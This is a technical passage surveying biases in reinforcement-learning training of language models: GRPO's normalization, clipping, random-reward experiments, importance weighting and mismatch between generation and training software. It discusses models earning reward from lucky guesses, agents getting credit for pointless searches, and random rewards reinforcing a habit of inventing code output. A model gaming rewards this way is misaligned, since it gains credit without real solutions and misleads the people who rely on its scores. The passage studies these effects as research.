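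The extra weight is nearly constant for success rates between 20 and 80 percent and rises steeply toward 0 and 100 percent. Very easy prompts gain as much weight as very hard ones, which weakens the argument that the division helps a model learn hard problems.

Real groups are small, and this weakens the effect. If k of G answers are correct, Bay and Yearick show that GRPO's update is exactly

(√(k(G − k))/G) × (average score of correct answers − average score of wrong answers),

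where "score" means the gradient of the log-probability. Without the division, the first factor is squared. In both cases it is zero when all the answers are correct or all are wrong. At a success rate of 5 percent, this happens to 66 percent of groups of eight. The extra weight on such a prompt, relative to one with a 50 percent success rate, is then only about 1.3 instead of 2.3.

Bay and Yearick applied these formulas to Big-Math, a collection of about 216,000 math problems for which a Llama model's success rates are known. With very large groups, prompts with success rates below 10 percent or above 90 percent would supply 13.9 percent of the total gradient without the division and 24.7 percent with it. In a simulation with groups of eight, the shares were 14.3 and 17.0 percent.

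The same simulation gave each of 6,000 prompts its own parameter and trained them for 150 steps. The hardest quarter of prompts averaged a 99 percent success rate with division by the spread and 88 percent without it. This gap overstates the benefit of dividing if both runs used the same learning rate, because the spread is at most 0.5, so dividing by it at least doubles every update. The separate parameters also prevent progress on one prompt from reducing success on another, which can happen in a language model.

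Groups with identical rewards are common in practice. *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models* (Mu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) sampled eight answers per problem and found that only 46.9 percent of the problems in one popular training set, and 27.1 percent in another, had both correct and wrong answers. DAPO keeps sampling until the batch contains only mixed groups, which raised its AIME score from 42 to 50 percent, the largest gain of any step in the recipe. Replacing an all-wrong group with a group from another prompt works much like enlarging the batch, because the discarded group would have contributed nothing to the gradient. DAPO still divides by the spread of rewards within each group.

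### Whether to keep the spread division

Dividing by the spread puts all prompts on a common scale. If a prompt's true success rate is p, the rate observed in a group of G answers has variance p(1 − p)/G, which depends on the prompt's difficulty. An estimate of 2 arcsin √p from the same group has a variance of about 1/G unless p is close to 0 or 1. This is why statisticians have long used the arcsine transform for proportions.

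Putting every group's rewards on a common scale is harder to justify when rewards can take any value. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) compares a group with rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 to one with rewards of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. Dividing by the standard deviation gives both groups the same advantages, although the answers in the second group are almost equally good. If the small differences between them are mostly grader noise, training amplifies that noise. *RAGEN-2* (2026) derives a lower bound on the noise in a prompt's gradient that grows as the variance of its rewards shrinks. *SAPD* (2026) omits the division for a similar reason but cautions that the argument doesn't prove the division harmful in general.

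*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications* reports that rewards on open-ended tasks improve faster and peak higher without the division, though it describes the division as often reasonable for pass-or-fail rewards. *AlphaBet* (2026) found that the division distorts a forecasting model's stated probabilities but leaves its accuracy about the same.

Several other papers compared training with and without the division. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) used Countdown puzzles, and *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) used grade-school math. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (Wang, Basu and colleagues, 2026) tested two models on eight math benchmarks each. *GDPO* (2026) trained models to call tools, with separate rewards for a correct call and the right format.

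| Task and model size | Score with division | Score without |
|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 1.5 billion parameters | 60% | 85% |
| Countdown, 3 billion | 86% | 84% |
| Grade-school math, 1 billion | 52.6% | 52.9% and 54.4% (two runs) |
| Eight math benchmarks, 0.5 billion | 34.2% | 34.2% |
| Eight math benchmarks, 3 billion | 42.8% | 42.5% |
| Tool calls, accuracy, 1.5 billion | 30.2% | 29.3% |
| Tool calls, correct format, 1.5 billion | 76% | 0% |

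The grade-school comparison also removed the length division. In most rows the difference is small enough to be noise. The two large differences go in opposite directions, and neither looks like a simple shift of effort between easy and hard prompts. In the tool-call runs without the division, the model learned to make correct calls but never improved on format, which *GDPO* attributes to unstable training with several rewards. The division seems to matter mostly because it affects the overall size and stability of the updates, and this effect depends on the task and the other settings.

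### Rare successes and lucky guesses

With pass-or-fail rewards and k correct answers in a group of G, GRPO gives each correct answer an advantage of √((G − k)/k). A lone success in a group of 16 has an advantage of √15, or about 3.87, while each success in an evenly split group has an advantage of 1. Subtracting the mean without dividing by the standard deviation would give advantages of 0.94 and 0.5, so the division roughly doubles the ratio between them, from about 1.9 to 3.9.

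This helps if the rare success is a good solution, but it may be a lucky guess. If the model reasons its way to the right answer with probability r and otherwise guesses correctly with probability g, its success rate is

p = r + (1 − r)g.

On a multiple-choice question with four options, a model that reasons correctly 5 percent of the time and otherwise guesses is right 29 percent of the time. Only about one in six of its correct answers comes from reasoning, but they all get the same advantage. Wang and colleagues call the advantage from guessing "spurious advantage".

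The extreme case is uncommon on such questions, because a model guessing at random would usually get about four of 16 right. It is more likely when the answer is a small whole number. In the MATH training set, a standard collection of competition problems, 24 percent of the answers are whole numbers between −10 and 10. A model guessing at random from that range on one of these problems would get exactly one success in 16 about 37 percent of the time. The same problem affects search agents, since a run with pointless searches gets full credit if it ends on the right answer.

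The underlying problem is that a correct answer earns the same reward whether the model guessed or reasoned. Even an exact gradient would therefore reinforce lucky guesses, and dividing by the spread of the group's rewards merely strengthens that reinforcement when successes are rare.

Wang and colleagues propose a replacement, SignBalance. When k of a group's G answers are correct, it gives each correct answer the same advantage c and each wrong answer −c × k/(G − k), so that the group's advantages sum to zero. With a 0.5-billion-parameter model, SignBalance raised accuracy from 29.5 to 35.4 percent on AQuA, a multiple-choice test, but lowered it from 56.6 to 53.6 percent on MATH-500, where answers are free-form. Average accuracy over eight benchmarks rose from 34.2 to 36.6 percent with this model and from 42.8 to 43.8 percent with a 3-billion-parameter model.

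SignBalance's gains may not come from removing spurious advantage. Dr. GRPO also weakens the emphasis on rare successes, but it scored only 26.0 percent on AQuA. DAPO, which still divides by the spread, scored 36.2 percent on AQuA and nearly matched SignBalance on average. SignBalance also has its own bias. As the formula is written, its advantages equal the mean-centered ones divided by the group's failure rate, so in large groups it maximizes the average of −log(1 − p), which puts the most weight on easy prompts. A single failure among 16 answers gets a penalty of 15c.

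### Common solutions gain most

Spread normalization favors prompts that the model rarely solves, but it treats all correct answers to the same prompt alike. Among those answers, training can favor the ones that were already likely. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (He, Fried and Welleck, 2025) found this "rank bias" in a model trained to write proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The checker accepts only complete proofs, so the model can't earn a reward by guessing a final answer.

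He and colleagues used GRPO to train a model on about 9,600 theorems, with 32 attempts at each. The trained model was more likely than the original to prove a theorem when given 16 attempts or fewer, but did worse when given several hundred. To find out why, they ranked the attempts at each theorem by their probability under the original model, then checked which correct proofs had become more likely. Training had usually raised the probability of common correct proofs, but almost never that of the rarest.

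A small neural network choosing among 128 actions showed the same pattern. Nothing in the GRPO objective favors likely proofs, so He and colleagues suspect that the optimizer causes the pattern.

An exact gradient can produce rank bias too. Suppose a model writes a common correct proof 60 percent of the time, a rare correct proof 1 percent of the time and a wrong proof otherwise, each with its own softmax score. The exact gradient for each score is the proof's probability times its reward minus the expected reward:

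- common correct proof: 0.60 × (1 − 0.61) = 0.234
- rare correct proof: 0.01 × (1 − 0.61) = 0.0039
- wrong proof: 0.39 × (0 − 0.61) = −0.238

The score of the common proof rises so much faster than that of the rare one that the rare proof's probability falls. For a small step, it falls by about 4 percent per unit of learning rate. Expected reward still rises, because the objective counts all correct proofs equally. Rank bias is therefore not necessarily an estimator bias, and a less biased estimator might not fix it.

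He and colleagues changed the reward instead. Under their "unlikeliness reward", the most likely of 32 proofs gets 0.75 if correct, the least likely gets about 0.99 if correct, and wrong proofs still get 0. They also tried two or three gradient steps per batch instead of one. The early steps push the common proofs past the clipping limit, so the later steps act mostly on the rare ones. Each extra step adds about 70 seconds per batch.

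The original model solved 7,707 of the training theorems, and the model trained with ordinary GRPO solved 7,860 during its single pass through them. Taking two steps per batch raised this to 8,008, and adding the unlikeliness reward raised it to 8,065. Success improved when the model had many attempts but fell slightly when it had only one or two. These runs also used a stronger KL penalty, which alone prevented the decline at many attempts but improved little on the original model. In a larger run, the full recipe solved 88.8 percent of held-out theorems within 128 attempts, compared with 87.5 percent for DeepSeek's own GRPO-trained prover. On the standard miniF2F benchmark, it scored 50.6 percent, compared with 51.2 percent for DeepSeek's prover.

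## Clipping and the random-reward experiments

PPO and GRPO also omit part of the gradient by design. Clipping removes a token from the update once the token's probability has moved too far from its value at sampling time. The removed terms differ systematically from the ones that remain, so clipping biases the gradient. To find out how much such biases matter, researchers have trained models on rewards that depend only on a coin flip. Some models became much better at math, even though such rewards should teach them nothing.

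### When a token's gradient becomes zero

For each token, the objective takes the smaller of ρA and clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A, where ρ is the probability ratio and A is the advantage. A common value of ε is 0.2.

Suppose the advantage is +1. At a ratio of 1.3, the unclipped value is 1.3 and the clipped value is 1.2. The smaller one, 1.2, is a constant, so its gradient is zero. At a ratio of 0.7, the values are 0.7 and 0.8. The smaller one is now the unclipped 0.7, which still depends on the parameters, so a good token that has lost probability can regain it. With an advantage of −1, a ratio of 0.7 gives −0.7 and −0.8. The smaller one is the constant −0.8, so the gradient is again zero. A ratio of 1.3 gives −1.3 and −1.2, and the smaller one is the unclipped −1.3, which still has a gradient.

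| Advantage | Ratio below 0.8 | Ratio from 0.8 to 1.2 | Ratio above 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | normal gradient | normal gradient | zero |
| Negative | zero | normal gradient | normal gradient |

Clipping stops updates that would move a token's probability further from its old value and keeps those that would move it back. It has no effect on the first step after sampling if the training software computes the same probabilities as the software that generated the text.

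Because the limits apply to a ratio, they allow likely tokens to move much further than rare ones:

| Probability at sampling | A rewarded token stops gaining at | A penalized token stops losing at |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.012 | 0.008 |
| 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.48 |
| 0.90 | no limit | 0.72 |

Clipping doesn't limit increases for a token that starts above 83 percent, because a rise of a fifth would take its probability past 100 percent. Probabilities can pass the other limits. The program checks the ratio before each step, so one large step can overshoot, and updates to other tokens can move a clipped token's probability.

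Rare tokens also reach their clipping limits sooner. In the refusal example, one sampled refusal with a positive advantage raises log p by roughly (1 − p)² times the step size. A step that raises the refusal probability from 0.01 to 0.012 would raise a probability of 0.6 to only about 0.62.

Suppose a model refuses 1 percent of the time, and a group of eight responses contains one refusal with a reward of 1 and seven compliant replies with a reward of 0. After subtracting the mean, the refusal has an advantage of 0.875 and each compliant reply has −0.125. The refusal contributes 0.875 × 0.99 = 0.866 to the gradient, and the seven compliant replies together contribute 7 × 0.125 × 0.01 = 0.009. Once the refusal passes the clipping limit, the gradient toward refusing falls by about 99 percent. If every batch raised the refusal rate exactly to the limit, it would take 22 batches, each containing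 a refusal, to climb from 1 to 50 percent.

Clipping doesn't always work against the rarer option. A common response can reach the clipping limit first because it appears many times in a batch. He et al. relied on this when they took extra gradient steps so that the later steps would act mostly on rare proofs.

### "However" and "Wait"

MiniMax (2025), a Chinese AI company, ran into the problem while training its reasoning model MiniMax-M1. With GRPO, the model failed to develop long chains of reasoning, which the company traced to clipping through controlled comparisons. Words such as "However", "Recheck", "Wait" and "Aha", which often mark a change in the direction of the reasoning, had low probabilities in the original model. The first update on a batch raised these probabilities past the limit, so the words contributed nothing to later updates on that batch. MiniMax took 16 rounds of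 updates on each batch, so most of the training on these words was lost. DAPO had already raised the upper limit from 0.2 to 0.28 for a similar reason, but this only lets a token with probability 0.01 reach 0.0128, and MiniMax found it less effective in its own setup.

The company's remedy, CISPO, keeps every token and caps only its weight. The gradient for one token is

min(ρ, cap) × A × ∇log π.

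With a cap of 3, a token with a ratio of 1.5 counts in full, and one with a ratio of 10 counts as if its ratio were 3. Under ordinary clipping, both would have a gradient of zero if their advantages were positive. CISPO is still biased, as MiniMax acknowledges, because the capped weight is smaller than the correct one. On a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, CISPO matched DAPO's score on the 2024 AIME competition in half the training steps.

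Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, listed the 50 tokens that GRPO clipped most often in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, separately for rewarded and penalized responses. "Wait" is on both lists, along with numbers, mathematical symbols and connecting words such as "Since". "However" is only on the list for penalized responses, where clipping kept it from losing more probability, the opposite of what MiniMax observed.

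The lists count how often clipping affected each token, and "the" is near the top of both, probably because it is so common. We can't tell from them whether "Wait" was more likely to hit a limit than other tokens of the same probability. The tokens' probabilities are better evidence. In a separate run with a smaller model, most of the clipped tokens had a probability below 0.15. When Qi and colleagues removed the limits for tokens with probabilities below 0.1, the model learned substantially faster.

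They also removed one limit at a time. Removing only the upper limit, the change MiniMax's account would suggest, brought little improvement. Removing only the lower limit made learning much faster at first, but the policy's entropy then collapsed. Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability, so a collapse means the model gives nearly the same response every time. Removing both limits worked best.

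YSS, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *A Gradient Perspective on RLVR Stability and Winner Advantage Policy Optimization*, offer an explanation that fits these results. They call a sampled token likely if its probability is at least the sum of the squares of all the tokens' probabilities, and unlikely otherwise. Rewarding an unlikely token or penalizing a likely one tends to raise entropy, while rewarding a likely token or penalizing an unlikely one tends to lower it. The upper limit lowers entropy because it mostly blocks rewards for unlikely tokens, and the lower limit keeps entropy higher because it mostly blocks penalties for them. Removing only the lower limit should therefore make entropy collapse, as it did for Qi and colleagues.

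Without the upper limit, a policy can instead fail by becoming too random. When YSS and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model only on rewards for unlikely tokens, its text became increasingly random. They also tightened the lower limit, which removed more of the large changes in probability but did not prevent training from collapsing.

Qi and colleagues propose limiting the absolute change in a token's probability instead of the ratio. Their method, DPPO, stops an update if the sampled token's probability has already moved in the update's direction by more than a set amount. If that amount is 0.2, a refusal that starts at 0.01 can rise to 0.21 within one batch, and a compliant reply that starts at 0.99 can fall to 0.79, so the rule treats both sides of a binary choice alike. DPPO remained stable in all five of their large experiments, whereas CISPO collapsed in one and fluctuated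 or declined in two others. In a smaller test, capping the ratio at 3 made training less stable than leaving it uncapped. Qi and colleagues suspect this is because the cap reduces the weight of rare tokens the most, which is a weaker form of the same bias.

### A reward without information

All of these comparisons use real rewards, so the effect of clipping is mixed up with ordinary learning. Random rewards separate the two. If every response earns 1 with probability γ whatever it says, the expected reward is

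J = Σ π(y) γ = γ,

because the probabilities sum to 1. Every policy has the same expected reward, so the true gradient is zero.

Random rewards do not favor correct answers on average, even when the model is usually right. Most of the rewarded answers are then correct, but so are most of the penalized ones. After subtracting the group's average reward, the advantages of correct answers average to zero, and so do those of wrong answers.

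Clipping can upset this balance. Suppose a policy refuses 15 percent of the time and the advantages are +1 or −1 at random. While the ratios stay within their limits, the positive and negative updates cancel on average. If chance updates raise the refusal rate just above 18 percent, clipping keeps only the refusals with negative advantages, which gives an average push against refusing of ½ × 0.18 × 0.82 = 0.074. If the rate instead drops just below 12 percent, clipping keeps only the refusals with positive advantages, and the average push toward refusing is ½ × 0.12 × 0.88 = 0.053. The push against refusing is stronger, and it starts after a smaller change in θ, 0.22 to reach 18 percent compared with 0.26 to reach 12 percent. Over many batches, this should slowly favor the option that was already more likely.

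A consistent change under random rewards must therefore have a cause other than the reward, and clipping is one candidate. But a single improved run is weak evidence of bias. Even when the average gradient is zero, each update moves the model in a random direction, and these moves can add up to a large change over one run.

Even the average accuracy over many runs can rise without any bias. Suppose accuracy is a sigmoid function of an internal score, and training moves that score up or down by 2 with equal probability. A model that starts at 13.5 percent ends at either 54 or 2 percent, which averages 28 percent. The average rises because accuracy has more room to rise than to fall. The average doesn't change for a model that starts at 50 percent, which ends at either 88 or 12 percent.

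### Large gains from coin flips

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model specialized in math, with GRPO and several kinds of reward. The model started at 49.4 percent on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. These are the gains after 300 steps:

| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
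| The original model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| The original model's most common answer, on problems where it was wrong | 24.1 |
| A coin flip | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required format | 13.8 |

The gain from random rewards didn't depend much on how often responses were rewarded. Randomly rewarding 70, 50, 30 or 0.1 percent of responses eventually raised accuracy by 15 to 20 points, while rewarding none had no effect. Other model families usually gained little or got worse with random rewards.

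Much of the change was in how the model wrote its solutions. Before training, 65 percent of its answers contained Python code. The model could not run the code, so it made up the output. Answers with code were right 61 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent for answers without it. (One table in the paper gives 35 percent, but only 28 is consistent with the overall accuracy.) With random rewards, the share of answers with code rose to as much as 95.6 percent.

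If the accuracy of each style had stayed the same, this shift would have raised the overall score by only about 10 points. When Shao and colleagues made the untrained model begin each answer with a sentence about using Python, its accuracy rose by 15 points. Code therefore seems to explain much, but not all, of the gain. The researchers mention that training may also have encouraged the model to repeat itself less.

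Strengthening a model's habit helps only if the habit makes its answers more accurate. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B wrote code in 92 percent of its answers, but its answers without code were right more often. The same opening sentence lowered its accuracy from 41.6 to 22.2 percent.

Shao and colleagues tested whether clipping was responsible by removing it in three ways. They switched it off in the training code, enlarged the portion of each batch used per update, and shrank the batch. The last two leave only one update per batch, so every ratio is 1. Accuracy and the use of code both rose with clipping, but neither rose reliably over 650 steps without it. The results without clipping varied widely with the random seed, and some runs improved a lot by chance.

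In 2025, Shao and colleagues presented clipping as a hypothesis and left the exact mechanism to future work. In their 2026 revision, they name clipping bias as the explanation.

### Evidence against clipping as the cause

In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with nearly the same settings and got different results. In several runs on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, accuracy sometimes fell with clipping and often rose without it. If these results are right, clipping is not necessary for the gains.

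Clipping never affected more than 0.2 percent of tokens in their runs. They also calculated that, with their settings, the unclipped part of the objective is at least 17 times as large as the correction from the upper limit. They conclude from this that clipping provides no meaningful learning signal.

The calculation is weaker evidence than the runs because it compares absolute sizes. With random rewards, the unclipped part is noise that averages to zero. Accumulated noise grows with the square root of the number of updates, while a steady bias grows in proportion to that number. If the bias in each update were one-seventeenth the size of the noise, the total bias would match the total noise after about 290 (17²) updates. The calculation doesn't show how much of the clipping correction is steady, so it can't rule out a slow drift.

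Chen and colleagues found that entropy fell steadily in their runs with clipping and rose in those without it. This fits the binary example, where clipping favored the more likely option. But accuracy improved in some runs with rising entropy and in others with falling entropy, so a more decisive policy is not necessarily more accurate. When they trained the same Qwen model on harder problems from past AIME competitions, its accuracy fluctuated without improving much.

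Noise can change entropy even without clipping. For a choice between two options, Chen and colleagues show that random updates make the policy more decisive on average when each option's probability is between about 18 and 82 percent, and less decisive when the probabilities are more extreme. The result assumes a simplified update rule, but it shows that not every consistent change under random rewards comes from a biased gradient.

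Their own explanation is that random rewards do less damage to strong models. They define the damage as the total advantage that a group's correct answers would get from true rewards, minus the total they actually get. If n of the group's G answers are correct, the damage averages n(G − n)/G, which for 16 answers is 4 if half are correct and 1.75 if 14 are. But this is exactly the advantage that true rewards would give, so the correct answers get zero on average from random rewards, however strong the model is. This may explain why strong models are more stable under random rewards, but not why they would improve.

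Oertell, Zhan and colleagues compared training algorithms and found that with random rewards, accuracy stayed flat under REBEL and RLOO, the leave-one-out version of REINFORCE, but could rise or fall considerably under PPO and GRPO. They also tested GRPO on a simple choice problem without a language model, where it favored the options that were more likely at the start, while plain REINFORCE did not. Neither memorized problems nor a faulty math test can explain that result, so it is good evidence that GRPO itself is biased toward likely choices. But the falls in accuracy suggest that this bias often doesn't make a language model better at math.

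Research on faulty graders supports the same conclusion. *Checking the Checkers*, a survey by Gupta and Joshi (2026), reports that random grading errors multiply the average learning signal by 1 minus the false positive rate minus the false negative rate. Flipping 40 percent of rewards leaves a fifth of the signal, and flipping half leaves none. In one study the survey covers, Qwen2.5-7B trained with PPO reached 76 percent on MATH-500 with correct rewards and 72 percent when the rewards for 40 percent of the questions were reversed. When half were reversed, it learned nothing, although PPO normally includes clipping. In another study, restoring clipping raised a model's accuracy under noisy rewards by about 6 points. Those rewards still carried information, so clipping may have helped by limiting the harm from noise.

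### Memorized problems and low starting scores

Qwen2.5-Math's training data may have included the MATH-500 problems. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) tested this by training Qwen models with correct, random and reversed rewards on calculation problems that could not have been in their training data. Only correct rewards produced steady improvement. Memorization would explain the large gains on MATH-500, since random updates might make the model more likely to produce answers it had memorized.

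Shao and colleagues' results on the 2025 AIME, which was written after the model's training data cutoff, are consistent with this. Rewards based on anything other than the correct answer changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. But the AIME is also much harder than MATH-500, so the smaller gains don't prove that memorization caused the difference.

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks for memorization inside the network and identifies layers that seem to switch the model from reasoning to recall. It treats every question that the model got wrong before training and right afterward as leaked. This assumes much of what the study is meant to show, because any question the model had learned to solve would also be counted as leaked.

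Chen and colleagues argue that memorization can't be the whole explanation, because a Llama model trained on the output of a stronger reasoning model also improved with random rewards. Without clipping, its score on MATH-500 rose from 65.6 to 76.6 percent in 100 steps, before its gradients exploded around step 150. This shows that the effect isn't limited to Qwen. But they also report that both the Llama model's base and its teacher show signs of having seen MATH-500, so the result doesn't rule out memorization.

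Another objection, from Chandak, Goel and Prabhu, is that several papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, underestimated the original model's accuracy and then counted the recovery of that lost accuracy as learning. Qwen2.5-Math-7B is sensitive to its prompt. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up by Shao and colleagues, reports that a prompt of meaningless filler text raised the model's score by 19.4 points without any training, almost as much as random rewards did.

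Measuring how much of the gain is real would require testing the original and trained models with the same better prompt, since a better prompt might raise both scores. A low starting score also can't explain why the share of answers with code rose from 65 to over 90 percent during training under the same prompt. Random-reward training therefore did change the policy, but it may not have taught the model any mathematics it couldn't already do.

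### The same responses and rewards for two models

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used newly generated arithmetic word problems, so the models could not have memorized the answers. The researchers took two versions of the open model OLMo-2, one saved at the end of its general training and the other shortly afterward, when it had begun training on a more selective mix of data. They generated a set of responses with each version and assigned random rewards to the responses. They then trained each version on both sets, with 16 runs of 500 updates for each combination.

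| Responses from | Model trained | Starting accuracy | Average gain (points) | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | Earlier version | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier version | Later version | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later version | Earlier version | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later version | Later version | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

Within each pair of rows, the two models were trained on the same responses with the same rewards, yet the later version gained more. The number of correct answers that happened to earn a reward was also the same, so Chen and colleagues' account of damage can't explain the difference, and something about the model itself must matter. Mao and colleagues suggest that the later version already had the necessary skills but didn't use them reliably, and that random updates sometimes brought them out.

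The averages are more informative than the best runs. When the later version trained on the earlier one's responses, one run gained 66.5 points and the other 15 gained about 0.4 on average, so that row shows one lucky run and very little consistent drift. In the last row, the average gain was nearly 12 points even without the best run, so the improvement was much more widespread. Some of it could still come from the low starting point, since accuracy could fall by at most 13.5 points but rise by 86.5. Random changes to the model might then raise the average even with no bias in the gradient. Picking the best run also requires the correct answers, which random rewards leave out of training.

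In a second experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the problems with random tokens. They kept the instruction to solve a math problem, and some of the 32 runs raised accuracy on real problems from 20.5 percent to as high as 68.5 percent. When they replaced the instruction with random tokens too, accuracy stayed between 14.5 and 23 percent. The model can't have learned from the problems, since there were none. The instruction apparently led the model to write solutions in its usual way, and the random updates then changed how it wrote them.

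These experiments weaken any explanation that relies on clipping alone, because the same rule applied to both models can't by itself make one gain more than the other. Clipping could still strengthen habits that a particular model already has. The 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends that researchers testing a new training method include a run with random rewards as a control. Because single runs vary so much, this control needs several seeds, and their average is a better comparison than the best result.

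## Outdated samples, mismatched software and misestimated penalties

Score-function methods need samples from the current policy. But generating text is slow, so PPO and GRPO reuse each batch for several updates, and the later ones use outdated samples. Even new samples may not exactly match the current policy, because one program generates the text and another computes the gradient. Trainers also add a KL penalty to keep the policy close to a reference, but the most common code for it produces the gradient of a different penalty.

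### Importance weighting

Suppose a model refused 20 percent of the time when it generated a batch, and the first updates on that batch have raised the rate to 30 percent. Refusing earns 1 and complying earns 0, so the exact gradient is now 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. But only 20 percent of the samples are refusals, and each contributes 0.7, so the estimate averages 0.14. Importance weighting corrects this by multiplying each sample's contribution by the ratio of its current probability to its old one, which is 0.3/0.2 = 1.5 for a refusal. The average becomes 0.2 × 1.5 × 0.7 = 0.21.

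Importance weighting also stops old samples from pulling the policy back toward the one that produced them. If both choices have a reward of 1, the exact gradient is zero, but the unweighted estimate averages 0.2 × 0.7 − 0.8 × 0.3 = −0.10.

For a whole response, the correct weight is its probability now divided by its probability at sampling, which is the product of its tokens' probability ratios. If the advantages describe the old policy, the exact correction for one token multiplies its ratio by those of all the tokens before it. PPO and GRPO keep only the token's own ratio, which corrects for how likely the token is after the preceding text, but not for how likely the model now is to write that text. If a model has become half as likely to open with an apology, every token after the apology should count half as much, but PPO and GRPO omit this factor.

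Dropping the earlier ratios avoids a product that can become very large or very small, even when every ratio is within the usual clipping limits. If each of 100 tokens has a ratio of 1.1, the product is about 13,800, and if each has a ratio of 0.9, it is about 0.00003.

### What the missing ratios do to the gradient

Siboni (2026), in *Free Everywhere, Exact on Trees*, studied the shortcut on a problem small enough to sum over all 4,096 possible responses, each six tokens long and drawn from a vocabulary of four. The reward was 1 if the response ended in a particular token and 0 otherwise. Siboni shifted the policy away from the one that produced the samples and compared several estimators with the exact gradient. Some of them raised the product of the earlier ratios to a power between 0 and 1, where 0 gives PPO without clipping and 1 gives the exact correction.

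| Power | Mean squared error | Cosine with the exact gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (PPO) | 0.296 | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | 0.229 | 0.33 |
| 0.25 | 0.203 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 | 0.296 | 0.81 |
| 1 (exact) | 2.90 | 1 |

The second column shows the error in the estimated improvement in reward, not in the gradient. PPO's estimate of the improvement had a bias of at most 0.0003, so checking its bias and variance would not have revealed a problem. But PPO's average gradient had a cosine of only 0.20 with the exact gradient, an angle of about 78 degrees. PPO gives each opening the weight it had under the old policy. It also gives early tokens no credit for leading to openings from which the new policy finishes well.

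The poor direction harmed training less than one would expect from the cosine. Siboni trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, to fill in records with six fields. When the right ending depended on the beginning, a power of 0.1 raised the average reward early in training by 6.7 percentage points over PPO, with improvement in all 16 pairs of runs. When only the last step mattered, the gain was 1.9 points, with improvement in 8 of 16 pairs. Every opening is equally good on that second task, so weighting openings wrongly does little harm to what the policy learns. The exact correction was too noisy to help on either task.

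The missing ratios also have little effect if the policy barely changes between batches. On job-scheduling problems with ordinary settings, the correction beat PPO in only 4 of 60 comparisons. It did help on hard scheduling tasks when Siboni reused each early batch 30 times and then switched the correction off.

*A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* (Su, Liu and colleagues, 2026) derives an upper limit on PPO's error. Batch reuse, policy drift and clipping each add a term to it that more training steps don't remove, and the drift term grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps in a response. The actual error may be much smaller than this limit.

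### Tokens that follow an unlikely one

GRPO typically takes about four updates from each round of generated text, each using a different part. Tian, Xie and Wei (2026) took 1,024 in *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* With the usual clipping range of 0.8 to 1.2, more and more tokens dropped out of the updates and accuracy leveled off early. With a range of 0 to 5, the model learned quickly and then collapsed.

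Before the collapse, many tokens in penalized responses had become far less likely than they were at sampling. The researchers looked for tokens in these responses whose ratio had fallen below a tiny threshold, such as 0.0001. They then tried leaving different parts of the penalized responses out of the updates:

| Part left out | Result |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Collapse |
| Only the tokens below the threshold | Collapse |
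| Everything after the first such token, except other tokens below the threshold | Stable |
| Everything after the first such token | Stable |
| The whole response | Stable |

The missing ratios explain this pattern well. A token with a ratio of 0.0001 already has almost no weight, so leaving out that token changes little. If the next token has a ratio of 0.9, GRPO gives it a weight of 0.9, although the exact weight is at most 0.0001 × 0.9 = 0.00009. GRPO therefore keeps penalizing continuations of text that the model would almost never write. The model uses the same parameters for all its text, so these penalties can also damage the text it does write.

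However, the text after an unlikely token usually contains many more tokens than fall below the threshold. Leaving out that text therefore removes many more penalties, and that alone could make training more stable, regardless of where the tokens are. Leaving out the same number of tokens from before the unlikely one would test this.

The final method, μ-GRPO, drops a penalized response if any of its tokens falls below the threshold. It generates text in only a few large rounds, such as four in a whole run. It matched or beat ordinary GRPO's average accuracy on four of five models and trained about 1.5 times as fast on average.

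### Two programs, two probabilities

Samples can be off-target even if the trainer uses each one only once, right after generation. Most systems generate text with a fast program such as vLLM and compute gradients with another, such as FSDP. Both load the same parameters, but they can give the same token different probabilities.

The disagreement comes from rounding. Many models run in a 16-bit number format called BF16, in which the next number after 1 is about 1.0078. If a program adds 0.003 to 1 twice and rounds after each step, it gets 1 both times. If it adds the two small numbers first, the total is 1.006, which rounds to 1.0078. *Where Rounding Happens Matters* (2026) attributes the disagreement to differences in number formats, in the low-level routines that do the arithmetic, and in the order of addition. Mixture-of-experts models are especially sensitive because a tiny difference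 can send a token to a different expert.

*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) gives an example from the model Qwen3-8B. After "The problem states", the most likely continuation was "that" in the generating program, but in the training program it was a colon and a blank line, with a probability of 56 percent.

Such large disagreements are rare, but they can ruin a training run. The paper introduces VeXact, a generating program whose probabilities match the training program's bit for bit. In a test with plain REINFORCE and a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, training with vLLM as the generating program went well for about 280 steps, then the score on AIME problems fell from 0.293 to 0.067. With VeXact, the score rose to 0.534. The generating program was the only difference, which is strong evidence that the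 mismatch caused the collapse.

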